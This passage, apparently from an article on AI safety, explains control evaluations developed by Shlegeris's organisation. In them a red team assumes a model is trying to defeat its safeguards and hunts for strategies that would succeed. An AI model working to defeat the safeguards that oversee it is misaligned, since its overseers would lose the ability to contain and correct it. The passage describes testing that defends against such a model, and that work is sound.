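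For the rest, companies have to argue that their safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm. Shlegeris's organisation develops control evaluations, in which a red team assumes the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and looks for strategies that would succeed. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that expects some tellers to be dishonest and arranges its procedures so that they can't easily steal. A company that uses such a test argues from its safeguards' success against the hardest attacks the red team could find, rather than from a model's failure on an easy task. It therefore has to show that the red team searched well.
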